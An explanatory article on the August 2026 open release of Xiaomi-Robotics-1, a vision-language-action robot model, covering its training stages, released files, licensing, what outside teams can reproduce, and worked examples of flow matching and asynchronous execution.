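# The August 2026 open-source release of Xiaomi-Robotics-1: weights, code and what outside teams can reproduce

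## What Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is and the terms needed to follow its release

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi built it and published weights and code for it in August 2026. Xiaomi presents it as a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that other teams can use as it is or train further for their own tasks.

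Robotics teams outside Xiaomi will mainly want to know how much of the company's work they can inspect, adapt and repeat using the published files. Answering that requires some vocabulary, and a few common terms, especially "post-training" and "reproduce", have more than one meaning.

### From picture to movement

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the model, reports tests with real robots on four household jobs, including tidying a sofa. For this job, the model receives camera pictures of the sofa and the things on it, an instruction from a person, and readings of the robot's posture, such as where its arms are. One sample instruction in the training data is to pick up a pink pillow from the left of the sofa and put it beside another pillow. The model uses these inputs to compute a short sequence of movements for the arms and grippers and, if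 the robot has wheels, for its base and waist. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the pillow is in place.

Roboticists call each of those short sequences an action chunk. Because the model predicts a whole chunk at once, the robot can make several movements for each run of the network. With the earlier Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the robot finishes one chunk while the computer works on the next, so it doesn't have to pause between chunks (Xiaomi, 2026).

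Guo and colleagues describe the new model as end-to-end, meaning that a single trained system turns images into movements, without one program to find the pillow and another to plan the arm's route. The model has two parts. The larger is a vision-language model, a network that relates pictures to text, which Xiaomi developed from an existing one, Qwen3-VL. The smaller part generates the action chunk from the robot's posture and the information the larger part has extracted from the images and the instruction.

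The sample instructions that Guo and colleagues print are fairly specific. They include the object, where it is and where it should go, and some specify which hand to use. An instruction to clean up the living room is more open-ended than those samples.

### Weights, checkpoints and the three sizes

A neural network consists of code, which specifies the order of the calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the examples in the data. Code without trained weights will run, but the movements it produces are useless, so a release of code alone would give a robotics team very little to work with unless the team could afford to train the network itself.

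Guo and colleagues built the model in three sizes, labelled 2B, 5B and 10B, which have 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters (in practice, another word for weights). Most of the parameters are in the vision-language part, which has 4.4 billion of the 5.1 billion in the middle version, while the part that generates movements has about 600 million. A larger network can in principle capture more of the patterns in its data, but it also needs more memory and computing time, which matters on a robot that has to react while it moves.

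A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Developers can save the weights at any stage of training, or train a finished model further for one purpose and save the result separately, so one model name can cover many checkpoints. Xiaomi had six checkpoints of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, all about the same size, on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. One came from pre-training, and the other five had further training for particular benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A team that wanted to check a benchmark score would have needed the checkpoint trained for that benchmark.

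A checkpoint's name and size may not be enough to identify it. Guo and colleagues compared three model sizes by pre-training each on about 20,000 hours of recordings, a fifth of what they report for the full model. A 5B checkpoint from that experiment would have the same structure as a fully pre-trained 5B checkpoint but different weights, and there is no reason to expect the two to score the same.

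### Why Xiaomi collected data without robots

The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* compares robot training with the training of language models, which can use large parts of the public internet. No such store of data exists for robot movements. Pictures and videos of people tidying sofas are easy to find, but training a robot requires exact measurements of how the hand moved at each moment, which ordinary footage doesn't include.

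The usual way to get them is teleoperation, in which a person steers a physical robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera footage and the movements. Every hour of data requires a robot and an operator. Guo and colleagues call the method slow, costly and tied to hardware. They also say that teleoperated recordings tend to repeat a narrow set of tasks in a narrow set of places, so a team can double its hours of data without adding much that is new.

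Xiaomi got around this by recording most of the data without a robot. A person does the task using a pair of handheld grippers fitted with cameras. The cameras record the scene, and the device provides the gripper's path. The design is based on the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Cheng Chi and colleagues described in 2024, and roboticists call the recordings UMI data. As The Decoder notes, people can record this way in kitchens, offices, shops and factories, or outdoors.

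Roboticists use the word embodiment for a particular robot body, with its arms, grippers, cameras and base. Xiaomi (2026), on the model's project page, calls UMI data "embodiment-free" because it is recorded without a robot body. A robot can still learn from the data because of how Xiaomi represents movements. Guo and colleagues express an arm movement as a change in the gripper's position and angle, measured from where the gripper is now, and they align the axes across handheld devices and robots. Moving the gripper forward a few centimetres then gives much the same numbers whether a human hand or a mechanical arm moves it.

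Some differences remain. A handheld gripper has no wheels or waist, and the person holding it has a human arm's reach. Xiaomi addresses these differences in a second stage of training.

### What pre-training and post-training contribute

Xiaomi's first stage, pre-training, uses more than 100,000 hours of UMI data and is meant to give the model a broad ability to produce sensible movements. Each recording needs an accompanying text, and there are too many recordings for people to write them all. Guo and colleagues therefore cut the recordings into clips of equal length and had another AI model describe what changes in each clip, both in the grippers and in the objects they touch. For a clip of someone tidying a sofa, the description might read "the right gripper closes on the pillow, and the pillow moves from the floor to the seat." Xiaomi-Robotics-1 receives the starting picture and the description,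 and training adjusts its weights until it predicts the movements that produce the change. Xiaomi also includes some ordinary image-and-text data so that the vision-language part keeps the abilities it already had.

Post-training, the second stage, uses about 10,000 hours of data, most of it from real robots. Xiaomi says this stage transfers the skill learned from handheld grippers to robot bodies, including robots with two arms and robots that drive around. It also replaces descriptions of change with commands, so that the model can act on "put the pillow on the sofa" without a description of how the grippers and the pillow will move. Xiaomi's own robot recordings for this stage come from real homes and cover jobs such as tidying a sofa and sorting a shoe cabinet.

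Xiaomi says that after these two stages the model works "out of the box", meaning without extra training for the particular task or room. The claim is a little narrower than it sounds. In the home tests that Guo and colleagues ran, the rooms and individual objects were new to the model, but all four tasks, including sofa tidying and shoe storage, were in the post-training data. For tasks the model has never practised, the paper uses further training.

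### Post-training and fine-tuning

In that further training, called fine-tuning, a team takes a finished checkpoint and continues training it on data for its own task, robot or benchmark. At Xiaomi, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained model on four jobs that they had kept out of the company's robot data, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer. In the smaller of two trials, they used an average of less than ten hours of recordings per job. Post-training, which had a general purpose, used about a thousand times as much data. A university laboratory with a suitable robot could fine-tune the model on a few hours of recordings, but few outside teams could collect 10,000 hours.

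Xiaomi has used "post-training" for two different stages. On the project page for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, it means adapting the model to a specific task, such as putting earbuds into their charging cases, which a robot learned from 20 hours of data. The "full post-training pipeline" that Xiaomi published for that model in April 2026 is the code for this kind of adaptation. In the July paper on Xiaomi-Robotics-1, "post-training" means the large general stage.

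The announcements of the August release mix the two. *小米具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1正式开源，基于超10万小时训练数据* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news portal iFeng (凤凰网科技), first applies the Chinese term for post-training to Xiaomi's stage of more than 10,000 hours, then reports that the release covers the whole process from "real-robot post-training" to deployment. TechNode, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, makes the same two statements in its short report.

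Judging by Xiaomi's earlier usage, the wording probably refers to code for fine-tuning a finished checkpoint on the user's own robot. It could also mean that Xiaomi has released everything needed to repeat its 10,000-hour stage. It is safest to reserve "post-training" for Xiaomi's general stage and "fine-tuning" for what a user does afterwards, and to check any announcement against the released files.

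### Three meanings of "reproduce"

"Reproduce" is also ambiguous, because it can mean repeating a little of Xiaomi's work or a great deal of it. Re-evaluation is the least demanding version and means running a released checkpoint through a benchmark to see whether it gets the published score. Retraining is more demanding and means repeating a fine-tuning run from a released checkpoint with available data, then measuring the result. Full reproduction means repeating all the training, from the raw recordings to the final score.

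For RoboCasa365, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated kitchens, Guo and colleagues trained their model on the benchmark's official dataset, which has 100 demonstrations of each task, and then tested it on 50 tasks.

| Kind of reproduction | What the team runs | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluation | The test only | The checkpoint that Xiaomi tuned for RoboCasa365, the simulator, the evaluation code and its settings |
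| Retraining | The fine-tuning, then the test | A more general checkpoint to start from, the official demonstrations, the fine-tuning code and settings, and everything for the test except Xiaomi's tuned checkpoint |
| Full reproduction | Pre-training, post-training, fine-tuning and the test | The UMI recordings with their descriptions, the post-training data, the code for every stage, the original Qwen3-VL weights and far more computing power |

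If re-evaluation gives the published score, the team knows that these weights perform as Xiaomi reported on this test, but learns nothing about how they came to be so good. Successful retraining shows that the fine-tuning recipe works for another team that starts from Xiaomi's checkpoint. The retrained weights are unlikely to match Xiaomi's exactly, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the useful comparison is between scores. Only full reproduction would directly test whether Xiaomi's recipe, with its enormous stock of handheld recordings, yields such a model when another team follows it from the beginning.

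The first two kinds of check are fairly convenient in simulation, because every team can load the same kitchen. The sofa result is harder to re-evaluate. A team needs the post-trained checkpoint, a robot with an embodiment close to Xiaomi's, and a living room, sofa and pillows, which will differ from those in the original test. A lower success rate could then come from the weights, the robot or the room, and the team would have to run further trials to tell which.

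## What was released, when, and in what sense it is open source

Xiaomi announced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its code and weights. It put them online on 3 August and publicised them on 5 August. The company called the release open source, but that term covers different degrees of openness. Whether an outside team can re-evaluate or retrain the model depends on which files Xiaomi has published and on what terms.

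### From the July promise to the August files

Xiaomi published the project page and the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* technical paper on 16 July. The paper's abstract ends with "Code and model checkpoints will be released", which leaves open the release date, the licence and which of the three sizes would be included.

Chinese news outlets reported the promise in two versions on the same day. According to National Business Daily's report on *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the code and weights would soon be "fully" open-sourced (全面开源), suggesting that everything would come out at once. In 凤凰网科技's July report on *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, published half an hour later, Xiaomi said they would be released one after another (陆续发布).

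On 22 July, Hugging Face's page for the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* paper listed no models, datasets or online demonstrations. This suggests that nothing had been released yet but doesn't prove it, because Hugging Face lists a model there only if the model's description links to the paper.

According to the project's GitHub repository, Xiaomi released the weights and code on 3 August, 18 days after the announcement. On 5 August, Xiaomi's technology account on the social network Weibo declared the model officially open source. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported the news at 15:40 Beijing time and said the notice had only just appeared. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) published its report at 15:49, and TechNode published *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) at 16:30.

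The files went online on 3 August, and Xiaomi announced them on 5 August. A short gap is normal, since developers often check that the downloads work before announcing a release. The earlier date is the better choice for the date of release.

The three press reports all trace back to a notice from Xiaomi's own account, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. IT Home and 凤凰网科技 both relay the notice, and TechNode credits IT Home. The reports establish what Xiaomi announced, but confirming what it released requires checking the files.

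### Which files the release includes

The announced release runs from "real-robot post-training" to deployment and includes evaluation code for what 凤凰网科技 calls the related benchmarks. None of the three reports gives a model size, a training stage or a licence. One secondary account describes a 5B model under an Apache licence, with the training data kept private. That is plausible, since Xiaomi used 5B models for its experiments on the amount of data, and all six checkpoints of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 were about that size. Because the account is second-hand, teams should check the licence file and the model cards (the descriptions for each checkpoint on Hugging Face) before planning work around the release.

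| Item | What is known | What a team should check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Online since 3 August | Size (5B in the secondary account), training stage, number of checkpoints |
| Training code for real robots | Within the announced scope | Whether it repeats Xiaomi's 10,000-hour stage or only fine-tunes a finished checkpoint |
| Deployment code | Within the announced scope | Which robots and cameras it supports |
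| Benchmark evaluation code | Within the announced scope | Which of the four benchmarks it covers, and whether the tuned checkpoints come with it |
| Pre-training code | Outside the announced scope | Whether the repository has it anyway |
| Code for labelling the recordings | Outside the announced scope | Whether the repository has it anyway |
| Training data | Outside the announced scope; private in the secondary account | Whether Xiaomi has published any samples |
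| Licence | Apache in the secondary account | The version, and whether it covers the weights as well as the code |

A checkpoint's training stage matters as much as its size. A pre-trained checkpoint is a starting point for further training and a poor choice for running a robot directly; the post-trained checkpoint is meant for that. A checkpoint tuned for a benchmark suits that benchmark's simulated robot and camera positions, and there is no reason to expect it to work well elsewhere.

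Xiaomi must have about twenty checkpoints, many more than it needs to publish. For the scaling experiments, Guo and colleagues pre-trained the 5B model on four different amounts of data and the 2B and 10B models on the largest of those amounts. They then post-trained all six, plus a seventh model that had not been trained on movements before that stage. The other checkpoints are the full model at both stages, two versions fine-tuned for the washing-machine and printer jobs, and one version for each of four benchmarks.

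This makes it easy to match a download with the wrong published result. The success rates in the home tests, including 75% for the 5B model and 79% for the 10B model, come from the scaling experiments, which used shorter pre-training. If the published 5B checkpoint is the full model, the 75% was measured on different weights. The full model may well do better in a home, but a team that got 75% from it would not strictly have confirmed Xiaomi's figure.

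A team can easily check a checkpoint's model size from its files. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the weights of the three versions would take up about 5, 10 and 21 gigabytes. The team can't identify the training stage this way and has to rely on the checkpoint's name and model card. Xiaomi labelled its earlier checkpoints clearly enough, ending each name with "Pretrain" or the name of a benchmark.

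### What an Apache licence permits

Even when a file is public, copyright normally reserves the right to copy and modify it for the owner. GitHub's terms of service only let other users view a public repository and copy it within the site, so any other use requires a licence.

The current Apache licence, version 2.0, is among the most permissive in common use. Anyone may run, change, share and sell the licensed work, including commercially. Contributors also grant users a licence to any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses that licence. Anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed.

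If the secondary account is right, a company that makes laundry robots could fine-tune Xiaomi's checkpoint on its own recordings and sell robots that run the fine-tuned model, without publishing the new weights or the recordings. It couldn't market the robots under Xiaomi's name, because the licence excludes trademarks. It would also have no warranty from Xiaomi if a robot broke a customer's washing machine, which is a more practical concern for robots than for most software.

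The code and the weights may have separate licences, so a team needs to check both. The licence file in a GitHub repository usually applies to the code there, while each checkpoint on Hugging Face has its own licence entry. Developers sometimes set stricter terms for the weights than for the code. Xiaomi started from Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba published under Apache 2.0, so the base model's licence is no obstacle.

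There is some legal doubt about whether copyright protects weights, because a training program produces them, not a person. Explicit permission from Xiaomi is useful to a robotics team either way.

### Open weights, open-source software and open-source AI

"Open weights" is the loosest of the three terms. It means people can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. The developer may still withhold the training code or data and restrict how the model is used. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

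"Open-source software" has had a settled meaning since the late 1990s. The non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains a definition with ten criteria and approves licences that meet them, including Apache 2.0. Users must be free to modify and redistribute the program, and the licence may not exclude any group of people or field of work. The developer must also supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, not just a finished program that runs but can't be read.

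That last criterion is hard to apply to a neural network. For fine-tuning, the weights are the form a developer would prefer, and Xiaomi's own engineers started from a post-trained checkpoint when they trained the model to load a washing machine. But deeper changes, such as removing part of the data or representing movements differently from the start, would require the data and the original training code.

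The OSI addressed the problem in its Open Source AI Definition, which it published in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer has to supply three things under suitable terms:

- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
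- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item is a compromise. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and list the sources of whatever is public or for sale, but doesn't have to release the data itself. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected in 2024 that this gives up on reproducibility, because the public cannot recreate a system without its training data. Meta, by contrast, disputed that a single definition could fit AI models.

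The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the yes-or-no test with three classes. The lowest, Class III or "Open Model", requires the model's architecture and final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a description of the data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code used to prepare them and intermediate checkpoints. Every component needs an open licence suited to its type, although the framework is more lenient about dataset licences.

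### How far the release meets the OSI definition

The OSI's requirements make a convenient test because they separate the parts of a release that announcements tend to run together.

| Requirement | Case that Xiaomi meets it | Case that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to use, study, modify and share | Apache 2.0 would grant all four | The licence rests on a secondary account, and the weights may have different terms |
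| Parameters | Weights are online | None that affects the basic requirement, though intermediate checkpoints would help researchers |
| Code to run the system | Xiaomi announced code for deployment and evaluation | None, if the files match the announcement |
| Complete code for training | Xiaomi announced code for "real-robot post-training" | The announced scope leaves out pre-training and the labelling of recordings |
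| Information about the data | The paper gives the amounts, types of place, labelling method and mixing ratios | The body of the paper gives no list of tasks or recording sites, and no clip length |
| Sources of public data | The paper names three public robot datasets: Bridge V2, RT-1 and DROID | They make up a small part of the training |

As Xiaomi announced it, the release is not open-source AI in the OSI's sense, because it does not include the pre-training code. This is true however one reads the ambiguous phrase "real-robot post-training". Even if Xiaomi has published everything needed for its 10,000-hour post-training stage, the announced release does not cover the much larger pre-training stage before it.

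Whether the release includes enough information about the data is harder to judge. Guo and colleagues describe their methods in useful detail. They name the model that wrote the descriptions, Qwen3.5-27B, and report that labelling the whole collection took roughly two weeks. During pre-training, 90% of the samples came from the handheld recordings and 10% from image-and-text data. In post-training, Xiaomi's own robot recordings made up 85% of the samples, and the three public datasets together made up 5%. A skilled team could build a similar system from this account, but it would have to guess which activities to record and in what proportions. Whether the result would be "substantially equivalent" is hard to say without trying, which would take 100,000 hours of recording.

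Supporters of the "open source" label have a reasonable practical argument. Most robotics teams will never pre-train a model of this size, whatever Xiaomi publishes. They want to run the model, fine-tune it, change the code and perhaps sell the result, and weights and code under Apache 2.0 would let them do all of that without asking Xiaomi. Most companies that publish models use the term this way.

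The argument works less well for teams that want to understand the model's failures. If the robot often drops glasses, an outside team can record more examples with glasses and fine-tune the model on them, but it can't check the original recordings to see whether glasses were rare, badly labelled or handled oddly. By contrast, a programmer who finds a fault in ordinary open-source software can trace it to a line of code and rebuild the program without the fault.

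"Open weights with open-source tooling" describes the release more exactly, provided the secondary account of the licence is correct. Under the Model Openness Framework, the release has most of the components of Class III and some of Class II. The lack of pre-training code counts against a full Class II rating, and the lack of training datasets rules out Class I. Xiaomi kept its July promise of a "full" release only if it meant the finished model and the tools for using it.

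### Comparison with Xiaomi's other models and openpi

Xiaomi released the weights of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on 12 February 2026 and the full post-training pipeline on 27 April, about ten weeks later. In between, teams could run the model but had to write their own training code or wait. The August announcement of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 included the training code.

Xiaomi advertises an open repository of inference code, which runs the finished model, for Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, a 34-billion-parameter model that generates images and videos of robot scenes. Xiaomi added the training code for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 after the first release, so what it released for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August may not be final either. A team should check the repository's update log and record the exact version of the code and weights it uses, because a later addition could change what it can reproduce.

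Xiaomi still had no public datasets on its Hugging Face page in May 2026, three months after it released Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, set the pattern that Xiaomi is following. In February 2025 it published openpi, a repository with code and weights for its model π0, and in September 2025 it added the successor, π0.5. The repository has base checkpoints for further training, checkpoints already tuned for particular robots and benchmarks, and code for fine-tuning and running them. The code is under Apache 2.0, but the weights build on Google's PaliGemma, which has separate terms of use. A company that wants to sell a product therefore has more license terms to review than it would with a model based on Qwen3-VL. Physical Intelligence has kept most of its robot recordings private.

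Xiaomi has itself shown how much a rival can do with such a release. Guo and colleagues downloaded the base version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and fine-tuned it on Xiaomi's recordings of the four new jobs, following the procedure in openpi, so that they could compare it with Xiaomi's model. They didn't need Physical Intelligence's data or help. Physical Intelligence or a university laboratory could now fine-tune Xiaomi's model for its own robots and tasks and make the same comparison, which would be a more independent test than Xiaomi's.

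A public release may also differ from the model in the paper. Physical Intelligence describes two ways of generating movements with π0.5, but its openpi release supports only one of them for that model. Similarly, the vision-language part of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has an extra output that predicts movements during training. The robot doesn't need this output when it runs, so Xiaomi could leave it out of the published code without affecting deployment, but a team trying to repeat the training would need it.

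Some robot models are open in ways that neither company has matched. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions published OpenVLA in 2024, releasing the training code as well as the weights. They trained it on a public collection of robot recordings, so an outside team with enough computing power could repeat the robot training from the original data. However, OpenVLA builds on Llama 2 and its weights come with Meta's restrictions, so a company might find Xiaomi's model easier to put into a product.

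## Inspecting and running the model: from camera image to robot movement

A team that downloads Xiaomi-Robotics-1 can trace each prediction through the network, from the camera images, instruction and posture readings to the finished action chunk. In the earlier example, the robot is in front of the sofa and has to put a pink pillow beside another one. The paper on *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives the calculation in enough detail to work through a small example by hand.

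### How the two networks share the work

Both parts of the model are transformers, networks that represent their input as a list of tokens and update them layer by layer. A token is a row of numbers that stands for a small piece of the input. Qwen3-VL, the vision-language part, makes a token for each patch of a camera image and for each word or part of a word in the instruction.

Within each layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens. Every token has a key, which is a row of numbers that other tokens are compared with, and a value, which is the information they get if the key matches. The token for "pillow" may match the keys of the image patches that show a pillow, and so get information about where the pillow is.

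The second part, which generates the movements, is a diffusion transformer (DiT). William Peebles and Saining Xie developed this kind of network to generate images from random noise, and Xiaomi uses it to generate movements the same way. The DiT receives the robot's posture directly. It gets all its information about the scene and the instruction from the keys and values that Qwen3-VL has already computed and the program has stored in memory as a "KV cache".

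In the 5B model both networks have 36 layers, but each DiT token is a row of 1,024 numbers, compared with 2,560 for Qwen3-VL. Guo and colleagues made the DiT narrower so that it would run faster. The cache saves even more time, because for each chunk the computer runs the large vision-language part once and the much smaller DiT five times. Without the cache, it would run both parts five times.

The model's equations include only the current images, not earlier ones. If someone throws a blanket over the pillow between two predictions, nothing in the next input shows where the pillow was. A team that needs the robot to remember such things would have to add a memory.

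The model outputs a list of numbers in the same format for every robot, with entries for the arms and, for mobile robots, the base and waist. A robot without wheels doesn't use the base entries, so Xiaomi's training program leaves them out when it calculates the error.

### How flow matching trains the movement generator

The DiT learns from recorded demonstrations by flow matching. For each demonstration, the training program takes the recorded action chunk, *a*, and generates a chunk of random noise, *ε*, of the same size. It picks a number *τ* (tau) between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

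ã = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

When τ is 0, the mixture ã is pure noise. When τ is close to 1, it is almost the recorded movement. The DiT receives the mixture and the value of τ, together with the posture and the cache, and has to predict a velocity: which way, and how fast, the mixture should change to arrive at the recorded movement when τ reaches 1. Because the mixture follows a straight line from ε to a, the correct velocity is the same all the way along, namely a − ε. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the squared difference between the predicted velocity *v* and the correct one:

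L_flow = ‖v − (a − ε)‖²

During training, the program draws a number *b* from a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution, which favours values near 1, and sets τ = 0.999 × (1 − b). The average τ is about 0.4, and roughly 65% of the draws are below 0.5, so training concentrates on the noisier mixtures. These contain little trace of the recorded movement, so the DiT has to predict most of it from the images and the instruction.

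The program also draws four values of τ for each demonstration. Qwen3-VL takes the most compute to run, but its output doesn't depend on τ, so the program can run it once and use the result to train the DiT on all four values.

### From noise to action in one dimension

A real chunk contains many numbers, which developers normally rescale before training. Suppose instead that the chunk contains one number, the distance in centimetres that the gripper should move forward, and that the person in the demonstration moved the gripper 3 cm.

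Suppose the noise in training is −1 and τ is 0.4. The mixture is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.6, and the correct velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. If the DiT predicts 3.5, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25, and the program adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to 4.

When the robot is working there is no demonstration to aim at. The program starts from random noise and uses the predicted velocities to reach a movement in five steps of 0.2, a procedure known as Euler integration:

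new value = current value + 0.2 × v

The table shows one run that starts at −1. The first velocity is 3.5 instead of 4, and each later velocity is correct for the position the run has reached.

| Step | τ at the start | Current value | Predicted velocity | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −1.000 | 3.500 | −0.300 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.300 | 4.125 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 4.125 | 1.350 |
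| 4 | 0.6 | 1.350 | 4.125 | 2.175 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.175 | 4.125 | 3.000 |

The DiT runs again at each step, so it can correct the early mistake. If the same mistake came in the fifth step, the gripper would stop 0.1 cm short because no steps would remain to correct it. Using more, smaller steps would reduce such errors but require more runs of the DiT. An outside team can change the number of steps without retraining and measure the difference.

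Starting from noise is useful when there is more than one good answer. Suppose the gripper has to pass a lamp, and half the demonstrations went 3 cm to the left (−3) and half went 3 cm to the right (+3). A network trained to give a single answer with the smallest squared error would predict the average, 0, and the gripper would hit the lamp.

A perfectly trained flow-matching network instead takes a starting value of 1 to 0.80, 1.08, 1.72, 2.36 and 3.00 over the five steps. The first step moves slightly towards the middle because both routes are still equally likely. After that, the value fits a right-hand demonstration better than a left-hand one, and the predicted velocities point increasingly to the right. The same network takes a starting value of −1 to −3.

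The robot can therefore make different movements from the same picture and instruction. A team investigating a failure should save the starting noise, or the random seed that produced it, along with the camera images. Otherwise, rerunning the same scene may produce a good movement instead of the failure.

### The extra output used in training

The vision-language part's extra output predicts movements only during training. It follows Choice Policies, a method that Haozhi Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025 for controlling humanoid robots. The training program adds tokens after the image and text tokens. One holds the robot's posture, and the others collect predictions. From these, the network produces several candidate action chunks and scores each by estimating how far it is from the demonstration, so lower scores are better.

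The loss has two parts:

L_regression = (error of the best candidate) + (sum of the squared errors of all the scores)

The error of a candidate is the sum of the absolute differences between its numbers and the recorded ones. Suppose the demonstration is again a movement of 3 cm and the network outputs the candidates 2, −3 and 0.5. Their errors are 1, 6 and 2.5. The first part of the loss counts only the first candidate's error, so it is 1. If the predicted scores are 1.5, 5 and 2.5, the second part is 0.25 + 1 + 0 = 1.25, and the total is 2.25.

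This rule, which researchers call winner-takes-all, is another way to deal with the lamp problem. Because the program corrects only the candidate closest to each demonstration, one candidate can specialise in passing on the left and another on the right. If it corrected every candidate, they would all drift to the middle. The program still corrects every candidate's score, so the network learns to estimate which one suits the scene.

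Guo and colleagues added this output to speed up training. Training Qwen3-VL to predict movements directly makes its internal representations capture more of the details that matter for action, such as where a gripper could grip the pillow. These representations are then more useful to the DiT.

They found, however, that performance got worse when the DiT could read the extra tokens. They attribute this to the DiT copying the movements Qwen3-VL had already predicted instead of working from the images and instruction. They therefore let the DiT read only the image and text tokens.

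Guo and colleagues observed the drop in performance, but their explanation, copying, is a hypothesis. An outside team with the training code could test it by fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint, one with the block and one without. If the DiT's movements in the copy without the block stayed close to Qwen3-VL's candidates even when the team changed the picture, that would support the hypothesis.

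### The full training objective

The third loss applies to the ordinary image-and-text data. Here the network has to predict the next token of a text, which is how developers train language models in general. Xiaomi adds the three together:

L = L_flow + L_regression + 0.1 × L_NTP

Here L_NTP is the next-token loss. The three losses measure different things on different scales, and each one's influence on training depends on its weight, its size and how often the program uses that kind of data. A weight of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that language has a tenth of the influence. Xiaomi uses the same formula in pre-training and post-training.

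According to Xiaomi's paper on its earlier model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the team first taught the vision-language part to predict movements, then froze that part's weights and trained the DiT from scratch. In the newer model, both parts learn at the same time. Training code written for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 would therefore have to be changed to train both parts together before it could reproduce the newer recipe.

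### Moving while the next chunk is computed

A network with billions of parameters takes a noticeable fraction of a second to make each prediction. The simplest way to handle this delay is synchronous execution, in which the robot carries out part of a chunk, stops, and waits for the next one. If it moves for one second and waits 80 milliseconds, it loses only about 7% of its time, but its motion is jerky.

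Asynchronous execution, which Xiaomi describes in detail for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, removes the wait. The difficulty is getting the new chunk to continue smoothly from movements the robot is still making.

Suppose a chunk has 30 movements, numbered 0 to 29, and that a prediction takes as long as three movements. (Xiaomi's papers use various chunk lengths, and these numbers are only for illustration.)

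1. The robot carries out movements 0 to 19. The program then takes new camera images and starts the next prediction.
2. The robot goes on with movements 20, 21 and 22 of the old chunk. The program has already given the DiT movements 20 to 23 as the fixed beginning of the new chunk, so the DiT only has to generate what follows them.
3. When the new chunk is ready, the robot starts from its fourth movement, since the time for the first three has passed.

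The fixed beginning, called the action prefix, has to last at least as long as the prediction takes. Otherwise, the robot would reach newly generated movements that don't connect with what it has just done. The third step, timestep alignment, keeps the robot from starting the new chunk at the beginning and repeating movements it has already made.

To prepare the model for this, Xiaomi trained it with prefixes of random length, from zero to six movements. The team also aligned all the inputs at 30 readings per second. If the movements also come at 30 per second, six of them last 200 milliseconds, so a computer that takes longer than that to make a prediction would need a longer prefix than any used in training.

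### Why the prefix can make a robot less responsive

Consecutive movements tend to be similar, so a gripper that has been moving left for a tenth of a second will probably keep moving left. A DiT that receives the last few movements can therefore do fairly well in training by continuing them, while making little use of the cameras. If someone then takes the pillow away, the robot may keep reaching for where it was. Guo and colleagues suspected much the same kind of copying in the newer model, but here the DiT copies the robot's own earlier movements.

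Xiaomi used several measures against it. One changes the attention mask, the table that determines which tokens can read which others. Normally each movement token in the DiT can read all the earlier ones. Under the new mask, it can read only a limited number of movement tokens just before it, together with the posture, the images, the instruction and one general-purpose token at the start. On a diagram of the mask, the permitted cells form a Λ shape.

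With a prefix of four movements and a limit of three, the model can use the last three movements of the prefix when it predicts the first new movement, which helps the two join smoothly. For the fourth new movement, the only movements it can use directly are the three new ones before it, so it has to rely more on the images. Some information from the prefix can still reach the fourth movement indirectly through the first, which took it in at an earlier layer. The mask makes copying harder but still possible, which may be one reason Xiaomi didn't rely on it alone.

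Random masking hides part of the prefix during training, so the DiT can't depend on having all of it. According to Xiaomi's project page for the older model, the last few movements always stay visible to keep the join smooth.

The other two measures are simpler. Xiaomi added 10 to the position numbers of the new movements so that the DiT can tell them apart from the prefix. It also gave more weight in the loss to examples where the model's current predictions were far from the demonstration. These tend to be cases where continuing the previous movement is wrong, such as when the gripper should stop and close.

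### Whether the August code includes asynchronous execution

Guo and colleagues at Xiaomi used the asynchronous training recipe from Xiaomi-Robotics-0 when they fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to load a washing machine and do three other new tasks. It is less clear whether the public release includes this recipe. TechNode and 凤凰网科技 report that the release covers deployment, but neither they nor Xiaomi's project page for the model mentions asynchronous execution.

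It would be a little surprising if Xiaomi had left the method out, since the company had already published its complete post-training pipeline for the older model, and the method is central to how that model runs. But this is a guess from Xiaomi's past practice, and the public announcements don't confirm that the new inference code includes the method.

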